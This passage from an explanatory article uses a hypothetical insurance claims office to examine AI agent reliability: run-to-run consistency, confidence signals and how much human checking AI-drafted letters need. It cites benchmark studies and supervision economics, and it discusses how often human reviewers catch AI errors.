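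A trial can also easily miss the problem. In one of their tests, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens, but at some batch sizes it shifted more than half of the scores in texts of 384 tokens. An insurer that tested letters of only one length could wrongly conclude that its system was perfectly repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results at temperature zero also varied with the type and number of chips. They varied more for reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer and so have more opportunities to diverge.

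Even perfectly repeatable output helps the insurer only when the same file comes back, and the next customer's file will be different.

### The same request in different words

One customer may write that a pipe burst in the kitchen, while another with identical damage writes that she woke up to water everywhere and the kitchen pipe had gone. A human handler would usually see that these are the same claim. A model calculates its scores from the exact tokens it receives, so different wording changes the scores at every later step, and the model may apply only part of what it learned about one phrasing to another. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove this variation, because the inputs are different.

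Instructions can also be ambiguous. If the insurer tells the AI to refuse claims for "old leaks", the AI might count from the day the leak began or the day the customer noticed it. Both readings are reasonable, and the AI could choose one today and the other tomorrow.

### Good at hard tasks, bad at easy ones

If an employee can handle a complicated subsidence claim, her manager will trust her with a broken window, but the same inference is much less safe with AI. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested several generations of models on problems such as additions and anagrams. Later models did better on the hard problems but still made mistakes at every level of difficulty, even the lowest.

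A model's abilities depend on what was in its training data and which answers its developers could reward, and neither has much to do with what people find difficult. They also depend on how the model processes text. Chatbots became known for writing good essays while miscounting the letters in "strawberry", because they received the word as one or more tokens rather than ten letters. Developers have fixed many such failures, but the supervisor still can't assume that the simple claims are safe and check only the complicated ones.

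### Changes when the supplier updates the model

Retraining a model to improve one behaviour can change others, because it adjusts numbers that the model uses for everything it does. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou documented an example in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). When they asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, the March 2023 version was right 84% of the time, but the June version was right only 51% of the time, about as often as someone guessing.

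Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* suggests that if an insurer lists its AI's weak points, much of the list would still apply after an update. Toloka, which sells data for training and testing AI, found that updates mostly fixed tasks that a model had sometimes got right. Of the tasks that the model had failed every time, 93% to 99% still failed after an upgrade. Toloka has a commercial interest in persistent failures, so others should repeat the test.

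Many suppliers let customers stay on a particular version for a while. That gives the insurer time to run old claims through the new version and compare the decisions before it switches.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divided the reliability of AI agents into four dimensions, drawing on engineering standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers test it |
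|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Repeat each task and compare results, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with small changes | Reword instructions, reformat data and make software tools fail |
| Predictability | Whether its confidence shows when it is wrong | Ask it to rate its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules and how much harm that could do | Have another AI find violations and grade their severity |

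The robustness score is the agent's accuracy after a change divided by its accuracy before the change, capped at 1. If rewording the claims reduced the share of correct letters from 90% to 81%, the score would be 0.9.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well *calibrated* if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. But if it reports 70% for every letter, the supervisor still can't tell which ones to check. That depends on the agent's *discrimination*, which is the chance that it gives a correct result a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the ratings separate correct results from wrong ones no better than chance.

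The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that broke a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, would score about 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters.

### The formula for outcome consistency

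The measure closest to what people usually mean by consistency is *outcome consistency*, which covers whether an agent keeps succeeding or keeps failing at the same task. If *p* is its success rate on repeated runs of one task, the task's score is

(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

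Two systems can both be 90% accurate and still score differently. If one always fails the same tenth of tasks, *p* is 0 for those tasks and 1 for the rest, so every task scores 1 and so does the system. If the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task, *p* is always 0.9 and the system scores 0.8², or 0.64.

If the insurer ran both systems twice on 400 old claims, each system would get about 40 wrong per run. The system that scores 1 would get the same 40 wrong both times, so the supervisor could look for what those claims have in common and handle similar ones herself. The system that scores 0.64 would get a largely different 40 wrong the second time, with only about four claims wrong in both runs.

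However, a high score doesn't guarantee that she can plan. The 40 failures might have no visible feature in common, and she never sees the same claim twice in daily work. She therefore needs to recognise the *kind* of claim that goes wrong, and repeated runs of identical claims can't test whether she can.

Random errors also have an advantage, because a computer can reduce them by repeating the work. If the system that fails one time in ten decides each claim three times and the insurer takes the majority decision, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. This works only if the errors in the three runs are independent. The system that always fails the same claims would get those claims wrong all three times.

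The score also becomes less informative as systems improve. At the insurer's target of 98% accuracy, a system whose errors were all random would still score 0.92. An insurer comparing very accurate systems should therefore check how often the same errors recur, as well as the score.

### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. They used only the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning through several steps. To exclude deliberate randomness, the researchers set the temperature to zero for models that allow it.

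Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over two benchmarks. Accuracy didn't determine consistency, since two agents that were both about 50% accurate scored 0.55 and 0.67. The tracker also explains a correction to the consistency formula. The original preprint, introduced in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, used a formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so consistency scores calculated that way are too low.

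Results for three of the models show how accuracy and consistency have changed. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page.

| Model | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench outcome consistency | GAIA accuracy | GAIA outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
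| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 12.9% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 62.8% | 0.60 |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, was fairly consistent because it kept failing the same tasks. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled while consistency hardly changed. Consistency on τ-bench rose slightly, but with 26 tasks the difference amounts to consistent results on about one more task.

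Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its runs can differ more. Agents also tended to take the same types of action from one run to the next but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

Most agents handled tool failures and changes in database format well, but rewording caused more trouble. On GAIA, the worst-affected agent lost about a third of its accuracy when the researchers reworded the questions, and another lost none. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, which would help the supervisor more, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, it rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on τ-bench and fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on GAIA.

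The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, but the most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would particularly worry an insurer.

The gap between accuracy and consistency has therefore not narrowed in the models tested so far. According to the tracker, the four newest, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, improved clearly in accuracy without a comparable gain in reliability. In late November 2026 the tracker had no results for newer models, so it doesn't show whether the latest ones are more consistent. Very high accuracy would raise the consistency score, since an agent that is right 99% of the time can't score below 0.96. The benchmarks are also narrow, and the researchers used only one software set-up for each. A product designed for claims work might do better.

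### Computer-use agents on repeated runs

Agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing show the same problem on longer tasks. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in office programs, web browsers and other software. An agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. It solved about 42% of the tasks in some attempts but not others, so success on those tasks was partly luck.

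A demonstration could easily mislead the insurer's managers, because an agent that succeeds once might fail the same task the next day. Still, GPT-5 was much more reliable on some tasks than on others. It succeeded on 57.6% of single runs. If it had been equally likely to fail every task, it would have succeeded three times in a row on only 19% of tasks, but it did so on 45.4%.

Removing the randomness from three smaller models raised the share of tasks solved three times in a row from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. The researchers think some randomness helps an agent adapt when the screen differs slightly from the expected one. Small cosmetic changes to the screen reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 61.2% to 55.7%.

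Clearer instructions helped more. The researchers rewrote each task to spell out what counted as success. In another version, a simulated user explained what went wrong after a failed attempt, and the agent could retry up to five times.

| Model | Success on a single run | Success on all three runs | All three, with clearer instructions | All three, with feedback and retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
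| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 38.2% | 63.4% |

Vague instructions therefore cause some of what looks like erratic AI output, and the insurer could reduce it by defining exactly what it means by an old leak. But the researchers wrote the clearer instructions with the help of the program that marked the tasks, and the simulated user knew the results. The insurer lacks these advantages, so somebody in the claims office would have to notice that a letter was wrong before explaining why.

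The researchers also gave agents a plan based on the agents' earlier attempts, which can improve consistency but doesn't do so reliably. After two rounds, GPT-5's share of tasks solved three times in a row rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's slipped from 67.3% to 66.2%.

### Human workers vary too

The ten handlers whom the AI replaced wouldn't have agreed on every claim either. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a test at an insurance company in which claims adjusters independently valued the same realistic cases. The median difference between two adjusters was 43% of the average of their two valuations, as when one values a claim at £8,000 and the other at £12,400. For underwriters, who set premiums, it was 55%. Executives had expected about 10%.

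Those figures compare different people, whereas repeated runs of an AI are more like giving the same person the same case twice. Bradford Ulery and colleagues had 72 fingerprint examiners re-examine pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier, in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012). The examiners repeated about 89% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger, and 90% of their decisions that they didn't.

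An outcome consistency score, *C*, can be converted into a roughly comparable figure, the probability that two runs of the same task both succeed or both fail. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, this figure is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which averages (1 + *C*)/2 across tasks. The tracker's range of 0.55 to 0.87 therefore corresponds to agreement of about 78% to 94%. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because a handful of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is.

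By this measure, the better agents are about as repeatable as the fingerprint experts. The comparison is rough because matching fingerprints and rebooking a flight are very different tasks, and because the formula counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Still, it undermines the assumption that the insurer's workers are consistent and the AI replacing them is not. With one AI deciding every claim, a customer's payment may depend less on who handles the file.

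But human variation is often easier to manage. After years of working with a colleague, a supervisor may know that he is generous about carpets and makes more mistakes on Fridays. A colleague who is unsure can also ask for help before writing the letter.

### When variation is useful

Consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time. They regard temperature as a setting that trades consistency against creativity, and suggest that users ignore any measure that conflicts with their purpose. *Stochastic CHAOS* takes a much stronger position, claiming in its subtitle that deterministic output "kills".

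In creative work, AI output may even vary too little. *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which some writers received story ideas from an AI. Readers rated their stories as more creative on average, but the stories were more alike than those written without AI help. An editor supervising AI fiction might want to raise the temperature and discard most of the drafts.

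Some variation would help the claims office too. The AI might draft three apologies to a customer whose kitchen has flooded, and the supervisor could choose the kindest, but all three should give the same answer about who pays for the floor.

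## How checking time caps the number of workers replaced

The hypothetical insurer expects one supervisor to do the work of ten claims handlers. Four numbers determine how close she can get:

- *h*, the minutes a handler used to spend on a letter from start to finish
- *c*, the minutes the supervisor takes to check one AI draft
- *p*, the share of drafts that are wrong
- *f*, the minutes she takes to redo a wrong one

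She spends *c* minutes on every draft and another *f* minutes on a share *p* of them, so the average letter takes her *c* + *pf* minutes. It used to take a handler *h* minutes. If they work the same hours, the substitution ratio is

*N* = *h* ÷ (*c* + *pf*)

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, and redoing a letter takes the full 60 because she has to start again from the claim file. If 10% of the drafts are wrong, she spends an average of 16 minutes per letter and replaces 3.75 handlers. If 2% are wrong, she spends 11.2 minutes and replaces about 5.4. Even if the AI never made a mistake, she would still spend 10 minutes checking each letter, so she could replace at most *h*/*c* = 6 handlers. Replacing ten would therefore require faster checks, however accurate the AI became. At an error rate of 2%, each check could take no more than 4.8 minutes.

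Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives the same ceiling and recognises it as a form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a machine speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits the total gain. Lijo also counts the time a worker spends instructing the AI and waiting for it, which lowers the ceiling further. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will first let each manager oversee more people, but that the number will level off if the remaining decisions take a fixed time per subordinate.

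In OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare AI output with human work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI announced that its models could do such tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But reviewing the output took the experts more than a quarter as long as doing the task, and Lijo calculates that this caps the speedup from GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 3.6 times. When the experts also had to redo unsatisfactory work, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 times. The formula gives a similar answer, about 1.3, if experts reject half of the output. A model with fewer failures would bring the speedup closer to 3.6 times, but only faster checking could raise it above that.

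The formula assumes that the supervisor catches every error. If she catches 80% of them and the AI gets 10% of letters wrong, 2% are still wrong after her check, which is the old team's error rate. She redoes fewer letters than if she caught every error, so the ratio rises slightly, to 4.1. But if only 2% of the AI's drafts are wrong, they already have the old team's error rate, and an insurer that cared only about the average could send them unread. Whether that is a good idea depends on how sure the insurer is of the 2% and how much harm each error does.

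### If every error were signalled

If the AI stopped like a loom whenever it was about to get a letter wrong, the supervisor would no longer have to look for errors, and *c* would drop out of the formula:

*N* = *h* ÷ (*pf*)

| Share of drafts wrong | *N* if she checks every draft | *N* if every error is signalled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.75 | 10 |
| 2% | 5.4 | 50 |
| 0.2% | 5.9 | 500 |

Cutting the error rate to a fifth multiplies the ratio by five if there is a perfect signal, but adds fewer than two handlers if there isn't. Machine interference would matter less than in a weaving shed, since a letter that waits an hour for the supervisor's attention costs the insurer very little.

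Economists use a formula of the same form for human organisations. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), a worker solves a share *x* of incoming problems and refers the rest to an expert, who spends time *t* on each. One expert can then support 1 ÷ [(1 − *x*)*t*] workers. *The Turing Valley* (2024) takes a similar calculation from the economist Luis Garicano, who published his theory of such hierarchies in 2000. These models assume that workers know which problems they can't solve, which is often untrue of AI.

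AI systems sometimes notice their own errors, but not often enough to do the job of a loom's detectors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model examine the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. An agent or tool flagged a problem in only 31% of the runs, and no response fixed it. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but the agents mostly did not act on it. The photograph of the burst pipe on page 30 of the claim file is evidence of this kind. A better detector might therefore catch many errors that now go unnoticed.

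### Missed errors and false alarms

A realistic signal misses some errors and flags some good letters. Let *s* be the share of errors that it flags and *r* the share of correct letters that it flags by mistake. The share of all letters that it flags is then

*a* = *sp* + *r*(1 − *p*)

If the supervisor checks only those letters, and catches every error among them, the ratio is

*N* = *h* ÷ (*ac* + *spf*)

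and a share (1 − *s*)*p* of all letters goes out wrong.

Suppose the signal flags 90% of errors and 10% of correct letters. If 2% of drafts are wrong, she has about 46 of the week's 400 letters to check. About seven of those contain errors and the other 39 are false alarms. The signal misses fewer than one wrong letter a week. She spends an average of 2.2 minutes per letter across the whole workload, so she can replace about 27 handlers. That is roughly half what a perfect signal would allow, but five times what she could manage by checking everything.

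The same signal would help even with a much less accurate AI. If 10% of the drafts were wrong and she had no signal, she could replace 3.75 handlers. Cutting the error rate to 2% would raise that to 5.4. Keeping the error rate at 10% but adding the signal would raise it to 8.3, with 1% of letters going out wrong, half the old team's rate. If she would otherwise have to check every letter in full, the signal therefore lets her replace more handlers than a fivefold cut in the error rate would. The signal also determines how much the insurer gains from later improvements in accuracy.

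### How good the signals are

Most real signals are confidence scores, and some are nearly useless for deciding which answers to check. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) tested several scores on a small model that answered 81% of its questions correctly. The target was for at least 95% of the answers accepted without review to be correct. The best method, a small program trained to read the model's internal state, accepted 62.1% of the answers. When the score was the confidence level given in the model's own output, no threshold met the target, so a human would have had to review every answer.

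The model's stated confidence was still fairly well calibrated, because it gave most answers a score close to its average accuracy. Software can correct poor calibration by rescaling the scores, but rescaling doesn't change the order in which they rank the answers. An insurer choosing an AI product should therefore ask about discrimination (how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones) rather than calibration.

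Signals also get worse on unfamiliar work. When Alves and Vermeersch tested their best method on six new sets of questions, it could accept only 20.7% of the answers at the same standard, partly because the model made more mistakes on those questions.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a much more useful signal. Of 1,218 answers, 89 (7.3%) were wrong. The least confident fifth contained 64 of those errors, and only 2.6% of the remaining 975 answers were wrong.

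The table below applies these results to the claims office. It assumes that the results would be the same for letters as for the test questions, that checking a letter takes 10 minutes and redoing one takes 60, and that the supervisor catches every error in the letters she checks.

| Signal | Wrong before checking | Share she checks | Wrong after checking | *N* with signal | *N* if she checks everything |
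|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alves and Vermeersch, familiar questions | 19% | 38% | 3% | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Alves and Vermeersch, new questions | 35% | 79% | 1% | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| *Calibrated Evidence Inference* | 7.3% | 20% | 2.1% | 11.7 | 4.2 |

In the last row, one supervisor could replace more than ten handlers while keeping errors at about the old level. The AI would be wrong more than three times as often as the people it replaced, but she would usually know which claims to check. The new questions in the middle row suggest that she might lose this advantage if a flood brought in unusual claims.

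A supervisor using more recent models would still miss many errors by checking only the least confident output. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that the most confident tenth of the output was 98% accurate and the least confident tenth only 28%. But the least confident fifth contained just half of all the errors, so if the supervisor checked only that fifth, the other half would reach customers.

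### Two systems with nearly the same accuracy

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how much human review different AI systems needed. The researchers, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI, gave 16 systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence score, and any verdict that scored below a cut-off went to a human. The researchers chose the cut-off using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. They wanted strong statistical evidence that at least 76% of the final verdicts were right.

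On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time, but to meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence scores better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with a discrimination of 0.68 against 0.60. If a review took a sixth as long as doing the work, review time alone would limit one supervisor to replacing about 15 people with GPT-5.4 or about 20 with Claude Sonnet 5, not counting time spent on corrections.

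Accuracy and discrimination were almost unrelated across the 16 systems, so an insurer that buys the most accurate product may not get the most predictable one. The review figures for individual systems are less dependable, because a firm can only set the cut-off at scores the system gives. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate and Qwen had better discrimination, yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases against MiniMax's 33.9%, because none of its usable cut-offs came close to the target and it overshot. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence scores and needed review of every case.

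The target was also far below what an insurer would accept. When Chatrath and colleagues raised it to 85%, people had to review more than 90% of cases for every system. This was partly because they added a safety margin to the target and assumed, without measuring it, that reviewers would be right only 90% of the time. More accurate reviewers would make stricter targets reachable.

### When a sample is enough

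Factories often check a sample instead of every item. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Western Electric and later Bell Labs, worked out when this is safe. He distinguished ordinary random variation around a steady average from variation with a particular cause, such as a worn tool. If a process shows only the ordinary kind, it is stable, and a sample is a good guide to the items that nobody has inspected. According to Western Electric's inspection procedures, sampling is usually cheaper, but inspecting every item was common before a quality control programme began.

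Buyers can demand evidence of stability too. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, in the early 1980s Ford required its suppliers to show that their production was in statistical control.

Shewhart judged stability with a *control chart*. Suppose the supervisor checks 100 of the 400 letters each week, and the AI normally gets 2% wrong. The standard deviation of the weekly error rate is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 100), or 1.4 percentage points. The chart's upper limit is usually three standard deviations above the average, so here the limit is 6.2%. If she finds seven or more errors in a week's sample, something has probably changed.

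Checking only a quarter of the letters raises her ratio to about 21. But in an average week she finds only two of the eight wrong letters, and the other six go out. She can estimate from the sample how many letters are wrong, but not which of the unchecked ones are.

She can use one bad letter in the sample to find the others if the errors follow a pattern, but not if they are random.

When output varies, the sample also predicts next week's errors less reliably. If a supplier's update doubled the error rate to 4%, her chart would have about an 11% chance of showing the change in any one week. Detecting it would take more than nine weeks on average, and by then the AI would have produced about 75 more wrong letters than usual. She could notice sooner by checking more letters, but that would lower her ratio. Confidence scores can also become less reliable, so Alves and Vermeersch recommend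 having people review some of the high-confidence answers.

Showing that an AI's work is reliable enough to go unchecked takes a lot of checking. Lijo points out that someone who checks *n* outputs and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 0.2% of letters are wrong, the supervisor would have to check about 1,500 without finding an error, which would take her 250 hours. She might have to repeat this after an update, since Chatrath and colleagues hold that a system needs fresh testing whenever it changes materially.

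Even a large sample is of limited use if nobody knows how reliable the checker is. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that one person's verdict on each output generally can't establish the true error rate when that person's reliability is unknown. When the supervisor finds errors in 2% of letters, the true rate is 2.5% if she catches four-fifths of the faulty letters and 5% if she catches two-fifths.

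### When a check pays

The statistician W. Edwards Deming disliked routine sampling because it guaranteed that some customers would get defective goods. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes the rule Deming proposed in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Otherwise it should inspect none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the conditions for this rule, including that inspection of the final product will reveal any defective part, and takes the share of defective parts from a control chart.

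A defective letter can get past the person checking it, so the rule needs one more term. If *d* is the chance that a check catches an error and *L* is the harm that an escaped error does, a check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > the cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $10 and catches 80% of errors. If 2% of letters are wrong, the check is worth its cost only when an error does more than $625 of harm. At an error rate of 0.2%, that threshold rises to $6,250. (Strictly, *L* is the harm minus the cost of correcting the error.) The wrongful burst-pipe refusal costs the customer £3,000, or roughly $4,000, which would justify a check at the 2% rate but not at 0.2%. As the AI improves, it can become reasonable to stop checking for errors that still do serious harm to the people they affect.

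The right value of *p* is the error rate for the kind of letter in front of her. If 10% of burst-pipe refusals are wrong, checking one is worthwhile whenever an error would do more than $125 of harm. Most letters that only confirm a payment may not be worth checking. An insurer that knows only its average error rate will check too many safe letters or too few risky ones.

If the supervisor has time for only some of the worthwhile checks, she should start with those that prevent the most harm per minute. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues for ranking outputs by the chance of an error, whether a reviewer could fix it, how serious it would be and the effort needed to review the output. In a test with enough time to review a fifth of the outputs, this ranking did almost no better than ranking by the chance of error alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers, but it did better on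 another. The benefit of the fuller ranking depended on assumptions about which errors reviewers could fix.

The supervisor could also give every letter a shorter check. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*k*), where *k* is the average time it takes to find one. The first few minutes are the most productive, so at some point another minute costs more than it is likely to save. With *L* measured in minutes of work, the best checking time is

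*V* = *k* × ln(*p*/*p*₀), where *p*₀ = *k* ÷ (*L* − *f*)

If *p* is below *p*₀, she shouldn't check at all. The table applies this to the claims office, with *k* at 5 minutes, *f* at 60, and her time at £30 an hour.

| Harm from an escaped error | Share of drafts wrong | Best checking time | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| £300 | 10% | 12 minutes | 3.5 |
| £300 | 2% | 4 minutes | 13 |
| £3,000 | 10% | 24 minutes | 2.0 |
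| £3,000 | 2% | 16 minutes | 3.5 |

When errors are cheap, a more accurate AI can let the supervisor replace more than ten handlers, because she can read faster and let some errors through. If each error costs £300, about 0.9% of letters would go out wrong whether the AI got 10% or 2% of them wrong, because she would use the improved accuracy to save time. If each error costs £3,000, even the more accurate AI lets her replace only three or four people.

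These savings depend on knowing the error rate. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times as accurate as it is will appear about 12 minutes faster per task, but will actually lose 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. Underestimating the AI's accuracy by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes.

Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in business briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment doesn't show how a human supervisor would react.

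### Verification as the bottleneck

Catalini and colleagues build a model of the whole economy on the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying it. They write the cost of verification as

*c*ᴴ = *wt* ÷ *S*

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is how long it takes for the truth about an output to emerge, and *S* is the expert's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good bet. An experienced person can often judge sooner, but experts may become so expensive that their higher pay outweighs their speed. Experience can also run down if juniors get less practice.

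In this model, a firm will pay at most *B* to verify a task. Work is safe to automate if the AI is cheaper than a human and verification costs less than *B*. If the AI is cheaper but verification costs more than *B*, the work falls into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms are tempted to use the output unchecked. In the claims office, *B* corresponds to *p* × *d* × *L*, with *L* limited to the harm the insurer has to pay for. If most wronged customers never complain, the insurer's *L* is much smaller than theirs, and it will skip checks that would be worthwhile if customers' losses were counted too. Stricter liability would raise *B* and make more checks worthwhile for the insurer.

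The AI's accuracy appears in neither their cost of verification nor the ceiling *h*/*c*, which supports their claim that better AI won't remove the bottleneck by itself. But they assume unverified output adds nothing to useful production, which is too strict for routine work. If the AI writes 2,400 letters a week at 98% accuracy and the supervisor can check only 240, about 2,117 of the remaining 2,160 are still right. The model also assigns a high cost of verification whenever the truth takes a long time to emerge. A wrongful refusal might not come to light for months, yet the supervisor could discover it in a few minutes by opening the right page of the file.

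### Checking once at the end of a chain

A firm can also raise the ratio by having the AI do several steps in a row and checking only the last one. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model this in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. If a worker needs *t* minutes to instruct the AI and check one attempt, and the AI succeeds with probability *q*, the worker spends an average of *t*/*q* minutes, because they have to repeat failed attempts. For a chain, the worker checks only the final output, so the average is the last step's *t* divided by the product of all the steps' success probabilities.

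In one of the paper's examples, a worker takes 25 minutes to do the first of three steps by hand and 6 minutes to do the second. (The paper doesn't specify the unit of time, so minutes are assumed here.) The AI succeeds at the three steps with probabilities of 95%, 30% and 90%, and checking the third takes the worker 4 minutes. If each step is judged separately, it is best for the worker to do the first two and the AI the third, which takes an average of 25 + 6 + 4/0.9, or 35.4 minutes, of the worker's time. If the AI does all three, it gets the whole chain right only about a quarter of the time, but each attempt takes the worker just 4 minutes to check. The average time per success is therefore 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes, so the firm does better by giving the AI the second step as well, even though the AI usually fails at it.

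In the claims office, the AI has to extract the facts from the file, apply the policy and write the letter. If the supervisor spent 10 minutes checking each step, *c* would be 30 and she could replace at most two handlers. If she checked only the letter, she could replace up to six. Demirer and colleagues find that steps done by AI are next to each other in real workflows more often than chance would predict, as one would expect if firms were reducing checks in this way.

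Their calculation works only if the final check reveals any earlier failure in the chain. A programmer may be able to run a test that does this. A supervisor who reads only the letter can't tell that the AI misread a photograph two steps earlier, so she would approve the first attempt instead of asking for another. Wang and colleagues found that errors in their failed runs typically began less than a fifth of the way through and became visible much later. To catch such an error, the supervisor would have to go back to the file, and checking it would take up the minutes that chaining saved.

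## How well one person catches AI errors

If the AI gets 10% of the claims letters wrong, the supervisor has to catch four-fifths of the errors to match the old team's error rate of 2%. If she catches only two-fifths, 6% of the letters go out wrong, three times the old rate.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks each with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made a mistake that caused an automatic test to fail in two, and wrote code that passed the test but contained a silent error in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the test covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which there were results, or 39%.

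Participants checked beyond the test in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases they did something generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero. Participants produced this kind of evidence in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

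In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An insurer therefore can't find the bad letters by asking the supervisor which ones she felt unsure about. The 39% is only a rough guide to other work, because the share of participants who fixed an error ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

### Attention that fades

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and report whenever it took a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may start to require stronger evidence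 before reporting one.

The claims supervisor's task is easier than watching Mackworth's pointer in one respect, because the pointer moved on, while a letter stays on her screen until she signs it. Her attention is more likely to slip because the letters keep being right. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a failed test, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The evidence is weak because only six people were in the second situation, but it suggests that an obvious failure makes people careful only briefly. If 2% of letters are wrong, the supervisor reads an average of 49 good ones for every bad one.

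### Rare errors

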